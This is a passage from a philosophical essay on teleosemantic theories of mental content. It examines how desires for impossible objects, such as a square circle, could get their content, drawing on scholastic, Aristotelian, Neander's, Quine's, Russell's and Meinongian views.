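The medieval Aristotelians, or scholastics, also gave an answer, which Klima (2023) defends in *Teleology, Intentionality, Naturalism*. If he pours water into a glass to drink it, the water also replaces the air in the glass. Replacing the air is a result of his action but not its goal, although it would be the goal if he were doing a chemistry experiment. The goal is what the agent intends, and it depends on how the agent thinks of it. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta but not his mother, although Jocasta was his mother. The scholastics called the way a mind represents an object its *ratio*, and Klima uses this to tell one goal from another.

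Klima considers the objection that a goal must be either a later event, which can't act on the present, or a representation in the brain, which ordinary science can study without mentioning goals. He replies that only an efficient cause, the kind that produces a change, has to be actual to act. A goal is a different kind of cause and need not exist. He also argues that brain states can't replace the ratio, because a ratio is essentially a representation of something, while a brain state is only contingently connected with what it represents. Studying the brain would therefore be like examining the magnetic patterns on a hard drive without knowing the code.

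This account distinguishes Leo's goal from the child's, since each thinks of a different thing. But it doesn't offer the explanation of representation that teleosemantics was meant to provide. In Klima's theory, a circuit breaker has a purpose because it serves a person who intends to prevent fires, and that intention depends on a representation. If every purpose ultimately depends on a representation in this way, purposes can't explain representation. Klima accepts this because he thinks goals can't be reduced to physical facts.

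The scholastic's account of concepts also leads back to composition. He holds that a concept is the form of its object, present in the mind in a different way than in the object. A person who thinks of a circle has its form in mind without becoming round. But a square circle has no form, because nothing could be one. The scholastic would have to say that Leo has the forms of a square and of a circle and joins them in thought.

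### What natural ends cost

The main drawback of the Aristotelian view is that it makes ends a basic feature of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* lists the biologist Ernst Mayr's reasons why biologists have distrusted teleological notions: they seem to require a special life force or causes that act backwards in time, to conflict with mechanistic explanation, and to ascribe minds to things that have none. The powers view can answer at least two of these worries. As Tugby points out, a knife can be for cutting even if it never cuts anything, and there is then no future event to act on the present. Ends also need not involve minds, since Aristotle never thought that roots know where they are going.

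Conflict with mechanistic explanation is harder to avoid, because Koons believes that living things have powers beyond those of their particles. He argues that quantum theory leaves no compelling reason to think that the facts about particles settle all the large-scale facts. Even if he is right, it would not follow that living things have special powers of growth, perception or thought.

The entry adds the complaint that nobody can test claims about such ends. According to Ariew, Aristotle inferred that these ends exist because they best explain what we observe. Some animals regularly have sharp teeth in front and broad ones behind, and animals with other arrangements die. Aristotle thought this could hardly be a coincidence and concluded that the teeth grow that way for the sake of the animal's flourishing. But Darwin's theory explains the same pattern without basic ends, so anyone who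 believes in them needs a further reason, such as an argument like the Great Grazing Ground.

Pruss also treats regularity as the main evidence for ends, but insists that the two are logically independent, since every sheep could happen to have three legs and still be meant by nature to have four. To show that we rely on the connection, he imagines someone who claims that salmon are by nature meant to prove theorems in topology and all fall short. We reject this claim because salmon brains are so unsuited to topology.

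By that standard, Leo's failures count against a natural end of getting square circles, because no human being has ever got one or could. His rejection of every figure that lacks either roundness or corners is better evidence of what he wants. But this evidence fits both a power to pursue things that fall under two concepts and a power with an exception for combinations whose impossibility Leo has not yet recognised. Pruss writes that the conditions built into a power may be infinitely complex. A nature can therefore settle which rule Leo is supposed to follow, but we would have to rely on simplicity, much as Millikan does, to find out which rule it is.

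Another problem is explaining why we don't find futile ends. Nothing in the bare idea of a natural end rules out snakes whose purpose is to fly, or apes whose purpose is to turn themselves into gold by sunbathing, and Pruss wonders why nature doesn't contain them. He thinks the best explanation is that God directs natural things to their ends. Koons also infers a designer, though he denies that having an end by nature means having a designer. Someone who wants a naturalistic account can't use an explanation of this kind. If we find only ends that selection would favour, that is some reason to suspect that selection explains them.

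An Aristotelian has a good answer in Leo's case, whether or not there is a designer. Leo's nature doesn't have to include a futile end. It includes the ability to form and combine concepts and a will that can pursue whatever he thinks is good. Both are useful, and it would be hard to check every combination of concepts for hidden contradictions first. His futile desire is a by-product of abilities that usually serve people well. On this answer, however, the square circle comes from Leo's concepts, and his nature only settles what his concepts of a square and a circle apply to, as history did in the composition account.

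## Denying that the state is about an impossible object

Accounts based on history, present powers and natural ends all came to rely on Leo's concepts of a square and a circle. A defender of teleosemantics who wants to avoid relying on composition can instead argue that the theory was never meant to cover Leo's desire, or that his desire isn't really for a square circle.

### A theory of perception only

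Neander's theory in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017) covers only sensory and perceptual representations. According to Martinez's review of the book, she does not aim to explain the conceptual content of thoughts, beliefs and desires. The restriction is reasonable, because scientists know a good deal about how a toad's brain picks out prey but far less about how a brain comes to want a unicorn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories notes that no naturalistic theory yet makes it clear how we think about democracy, quarks or even carburettors.

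The remaining claim to have explained intentionality depends on an assumption. The review *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental* reports that she takes most intentionality to derive ultimately from perceptual representations, perhaps together with some core concepts. If so, she has explained the source but has yet to explain the derivation, which is the whole difficulty in Leo's case. The review also points out that, even if the functions cognitive scientists study do produce intentionality, it might arise in other ways too, so a complete theory of perception might still leave thoughts about unicorns unexplained. Critics such as Christopher Peacocke suspect that teleological theories can't, even in principle, deal with contents that have had no selective effect on fitness, in which case the restriction is permanent.

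Restricting the theory to perception doesn't keep nonexistent things out, either. David Hume asked whether someone who had seen every shade of blue except one could form an idea of the missing shade. Neander's theory deals with such cases by holding that selection can give a system the function of producing a range of states whose similarities mirror the similarities among the things it responds to. A state in that range can then represent a value that no ancestor met. The review gives an example in which this leaves unsettled what some states represent. Suppose a system registers acceleration with five states, and selection settled that the first stands for none, the second for up to 1 metre per second squared and the fifth for more than 5. The third and fourth never occurred while selection was at work. They presumably cover the values from 1 to 5, but Neander allows the spacing of the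 states to be uneven, so the boundary between them could be at 2 or at 4.

Even without this problem, the method only fills gaps in a range, and a square circle does not lie between squares and circles the way a square with rounded corners does.

Colours raise a harder problem. On Neander's theory, colour perception represents the ways surfaces reflect light, which she calls "kolors", because the visual system has the function of responding to them. Mendelovici and Bourget (2020), in *Kolors Without Colors, Representation Without Intentionality*, object that colours and kolors are ordered differently. A certain red looks more like a certain violet than like a certain yellow, but the kolors of the red and the violet are each more like the yellow's kolor than like each other. Mendelovici and Bourget conclude that colour perception represents simple qualities, just as they appear to us, and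 that probably no surface has these qualities. If they are right, even seeing a tomato as red means representing a quality that the tomato probably lacks.

Neander grants that kolors may not be what colour words and concepts are about, but maintains that they are what colour perceptions are about. The disagreement is partly about evidence, since Neander relies on scientific explanations of how vision works, while Mendelovici and Bourget rely on introspection and on the role perceptions play in our mental lives. They suspect that what cognitive scientists call representation is a different phenomenon from the one that puzzled Brentano. If so, Neander's theory would not explain even a part of intentionality, which is a much more serious restriction than the one she intended.

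The Penrose triangle is a drawing that seems to show a solid made of three straight beams, each meeting the next at a right angle. No such solid can exist, because the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees and three right angles make 270. Each corner looks ordinary, and human ancestors saw plenty of corners, but no visual system has ever responded to the whole object. Someone who accepts Neander's theory can deny that perception represents the whole, or can build the content of the whole perception from the contents of the corners. The second option again relies on composition, this time within perception.

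### Directed at things without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think functions explain even less. In a passage that Mann and Pain quote, they claim that basic minds "target, but do not contentfully represent" objects and states of affairs. A frog's mind is basic in this sense. Hutto and Myin agree that selection explains why the frog's brain state is directed at flies and why a snap can fail, but deny that the state is true or false. They call this directedness "Ur-intentionality". They think content proper depends on social practices such as making claims.

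This view explains Leo's desire by social practices instead of biology, so it needs an account of how those practices produce content. As the drawing club example showed, such an account can easily rely on thoughts that the members already have.

Hutto and Myin argue that adding a function to a correlation doesn't produce a truth condition. Smoke correlates with fire, and a brain state might have the function of correlating with flies, but it doesn't follow that the state claims anything about flies. Mann and Pain reply that Millikan's theory doesn't add functions to natural correlations. On her theory, a bee's dance is supposed to correspond to the nectar because of how dancers and their followers evolved together. A dance can therefore fail to correspond, whereas smoke can't lack its natural correspondence to fire. A dance can also correspond by luck, if a confused bee happens to point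 towards nectar. When a dance is false, its falsity explains why the other bees find nothing.

Since Hutto and Myin accept the same mechanisms and the same standard of success, Mann and Pain worry that the dispute is merely about words. One side calls the condition for success a truth condition and the other does not. The worry seems justified in the frog's case. But Hutto and Myin also require content to present its object in a particular way. As the example of Venus showed, Mann and Pain's reply to this demand helps only when two thoughts share an object, and Leo's and the child's do not.

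John Haugeland gave a related argument that matters more for empty concepts. In his example, a species of bird avoids yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous butterflies nearby are yellow. Every bird also avoids butterflies with a rare pattern of red and green stripes, though these are generally edible. Haugeland held that we can't say the whole species mistakes the stripes for yellow, because responding to the stripes is part of how the birds' detection mechanism normally works. If functions can't explain a mistake that everyone makes, they can't explain empty concepts, since every application of the concept of a unicorn to an actual thing is a mistake. Haugeland thought that genuine representation also requires a commitment to treating objects as consistent, which lets one test the same property in several ways.

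Mann and Pain answer that this commitment might itself rest on functions that come from learning or culture. A more direct reply is that, on Millikan's theory, the birds' signal represents whatever made avoidance useful in the past, which was poison. Every bird that avoids an edible striped butterfly is therefore mistaken, even though none is defective. Functions can thus explain a mistake that a whole species makes, as long as the signal was accurate on other occasions. The concept of a square circle has never correctly applied to anything, so this reply covers Leo's concept only if it first covers the concept's parts.

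### Words without a thought

A bolder answer is that Leo has no thought of a square circle at all. This has some plausibility, since anyone who tries to picture a square circle ends up picturing a square, a circle or something in between. The person who wanted to know all about borogroves was wrongly sure that there was something to know. Perhaps Leo, too, has only a phrase, two clear concepts and a feeling of wanting something.

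Quine (1948) attributes a view of this kind to an invented philosopher called Wyman. Wyman believes that Pegasus must have some sort of being, because otherwise we couldn't even deny that Pegasus exists. He therefore counts Pegasus as a possible thing that isn't actual. But nothing could possibly be a "round square cupola on Berkeley College", so Wyman says that the phrase is meaningless.

Quine objects that people who hold this view have been led to reject proof by reductio ad absurdum, in which one supposes something and derives a contradiction from it. Euclid's proof about primes, for example, starts by supposing that there is a greatest prime. If the supposition were meaningless, nothing would follow from it. The theorem that there is no greatest prime would be meaningless too, because adding "there is no" to nonsense doesn't make sense of it.

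Wyman might reply that a proof is only a series of sentences, and that somebody can check that each follows from earlier ones by the rules without understanding any of them. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the proof disappoints the child, who then stops looking. The child must take the conclusion to deny the existence of the thing the search was for. Brentano made a similar observation in 1911, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intentionality quotes. He wrote that when someone correctly denies something, the denial excludes precisely the object's existence.

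A defender of the view could instead claim that only obvious contradictions lack content. The child would then have a thought of the greatest prime, while Leo would have no thought of a square circle. But what is obvious varies from person to person. A geometer sees at once why no triangle has two right angles, while a beginner may need a minute. If the beginner tries to draw such a triangle and then sees why it can't be done, this view implies that the thought loses its content just when the beginner understands it well enough to give up.

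Denying content to hidden contradictions as well would be worse. Suppose that in 1800 two people took up puzzles about positive whole numbers. One looked for two fifth powers that add up to a fifth power, and the other looked for four. Dirichlet and Legendre proved in the 1820s that the first search was hopeless. The second was not, as Lander and Parkin found in 1966:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

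In 1800 the two people used the same concepts and understood their tasks equally well, so it is very hard to believe that only one of them was thinking of anything.

Quine also objects that if contradictions were meaningless, we would have no mechanical test that works for every statement to tell whether it is meaningful. Alonzo Church proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement, whether it is contradictory. This objection shouldn't trouble a defender of teleosemantics much, because on that theory content already depends on a history that the thinker may know nothing about.

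The difficulty of picturing a square circle is weak evidence that we can't think about one. Descartes pointed out that we can understand what a thousand-sided figure is, although we can't picture it clearly enough to tell it from other many-sided figures. Introspection is not decisive either. Mendelovici and Bourget observe that people can tell introspectively that they are thinking about a white sandy beach and not the inside of a volcano. Leo could likewise report thinking about square circles and not primes, but the person who wonders about borogroves could make a similar report. What people can infer is better evidence. Leo knows that a square circle would have four equal sides and that every point on its edge would be the same distance from the centre, while the person who wonders about borogroves has no such inferences to draw.

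### A different content

One can also grant that Leo's desire has a content but deny that it has the content it seems to have. Another of Quine's invented philosophers, McX, claims that Pegasus is an idea in people's minds. Quine answers that McX would never confuse the Parthenon with the idea of the Parthenon. This answer is even stronger for desires. Ann already has the idea of a unicorn, so if that were what she wanted, her desire would already be satisfied.

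A more plausible suggestion is that Leo wants to find whatever other people call a "square circle". This is probably true of the small child in Clara's club who has never learned what a circle is, but it isn't true of Clara. If the club's members began to use the phrase for ellipses, an ellipse would satisfy somebody whose desire was about the phrase, but Clara would throw it away. Someone who has never heard English can also want the same thing as Clara without caring what anyone calls it. The suggestion also can't be true of everybody. If each member wanted only what the others call a square circle, none of them would give the phrase a meaning for the rest to rely on.

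Saying Leo wants the description "round and square" to be true of something has the same fault, because he could then get his wish by persuading people to use "round" for things with corners.

Bertrand Russell's theory of descriptions uses a description without making the thought about words. In Quine's example, "The round square cupola on Berkeley College is pink" becomes the claim that exactly one thing is a cupola there and both round and square, and that this thing is pink. The claim is false, but it makes sense, and no part of it has to name a cupola. In the same way, we can write what Leo and the child want as

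∃x (x is round ∧ x is square ∧ Leo has x)

∃x (x is prime ∧ ∀y (y is prime → y ≤ x) ∧ the child finds x)

Here "∃x" means "there is something, x, such that", "∀y" means "for everything, y", "∧" means "and", and "→" means "if … then". The two contents differ, and neither mentions an impossible object. This is the best of the replacements, but it isn't an alternative to the composition account, because it states in logical notation the content that account assigns. It also needs an explanation of how "round", "square", "and" and "something" get their contents. The joining mechanism, which leads its owner to a single thing that falls under two concepts, would supply part of that explanation.

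Russell's method works less well for attitudes other than desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it makes "The ancient Greeks worshipped Zeus" false, since there was no such god. A desire avoids this problem because we can put the whole description inside what the person wants. Ponce de León, who in legend searched for the fountain of youth, wanted there to be such a fountain and to find it. That can be true even if there was no fountain. There is no equally natural way to rewrite the sentence about the Greeks.

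Names also need descriptions. For Pegasus, Quine suggests "the winged horse that was captured by Bellerophon". If no description were available, he would invent the verb "pegasizes" and define Pegasus as the thing that pegasizes. This shows that we can deny the existence of Pegasus without contradiction, but it doesn't help a teleosemantic theory explain the thought, because nothing has ever pegasized and the verb has no parts with histories of their own. Turning an unexplained empty name, such as the overheard "phlogiston", into a verb leaves the same problem.

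### Nonexistent objects and impossible worlds

Alexius Meinong, a student of Brentano's, held instead that such thoughts do have objects. He claimed that for any group of properties there is an object that has them, though many of these objects don't exist. On this view, Leo's desire is directed at an object that is round and square, and the child's at a different object. The view also fits how people reason. If the Greeks worshipped Zeus, it seems to follow that they worshipped something.

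Russell complained that such objects break the laws of geometry. Quine found even merely possible objects disorderly, asking whether the possible fat man in a certain doorway is the same as the possible bald man there, and how many possible men are in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two modern theories whose proponents have answered such questions. Terence Parsons separates ordinary properties, such as being golden, from special ones, such as existing, and lets only ordinary properties define an object, so adding "existing" to the list doesn't produce an existing golden mountain. Edward Zalta, who follows Meinong's student Ernst Mally, says that objects can have properties in two ways. The fountain of youth is an abstract object that *encodes* being a fountain, meaning that this property is part of its definition, but it doesn't *exemplify* being a fountain as the fountains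 of Rome do. A square circle can encode both roundness and squareness without contradiction, since nothing has to exemplify both.

Even if these theories are consistent, a teleosemantic theory still has to explain how a function could connect Leo's desire to one such object and not to another. Nonexistent and abstract objects don't cause anything, so no producer of representations has ever responded to one. Appealing to the user of the representation doesn't help either. On Zalta's theory, the abstract square circle is there whether Leo succeeds or fails, and it was there when the frog caught its fly, so it can't explain why one action succeeded and another failed.

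Leo's desire could be connected to the object that encodes roundness and squareness through those properties, since his concepts are about them. That works, but only because his concepts have already given the desire its content. The object may help explain why "Leo wants something" is true, but it doesn't help explain what the desire is for. Nor would the object satisfy him, just as an abstract object that encodes being a fountain would not have satisfied Ponce de León. Tim Crane's theory has a similar consequence for teleosemantics. He allows true thoughts about things that don't exist, but the properties that such things really have depend on how people represent them, so a theory that explains representation can't start from those properties.

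Some philosophers use impossible worlds to make sense of conditionals about impossible events, and the same worlds can be used to specify contents. If a content is a set of worlds, and the set can include impossible ones, Leo's desire and the child's no longer both have the empty set as their content.

Selection can't say which set belongs to whom. Everything in the history of a desire happened in the actual world, and whatever that history implies about unrealised cases concerns possible ones. Let P be the set of possible worlds, and let C and C′ be two sets that may contain impossible worlds as well. If

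C ∩ P = C′ ∩ P,

the two sets have exactly the same possible worlds in them, and a history of successes favours neither. For a desire for supper, this leaves a good deal settled, because history can still pick out the possible part. For Leo's desire, the possible part is empty. Every set made up entirely of impossible worlds fits his history equally well, including the set in which the child finds the greatest prime.

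Millikan's preference for simple rules doesn't help, because the simplest set with no possible worlds in it is the empty set, which Leo and the child would again share. A defender can choose the right set by taking the worlds in which one figure falls under both of Leo's concepts. But then his concepts have already settled the content, and the impossible worlds are a precise way to write it down.
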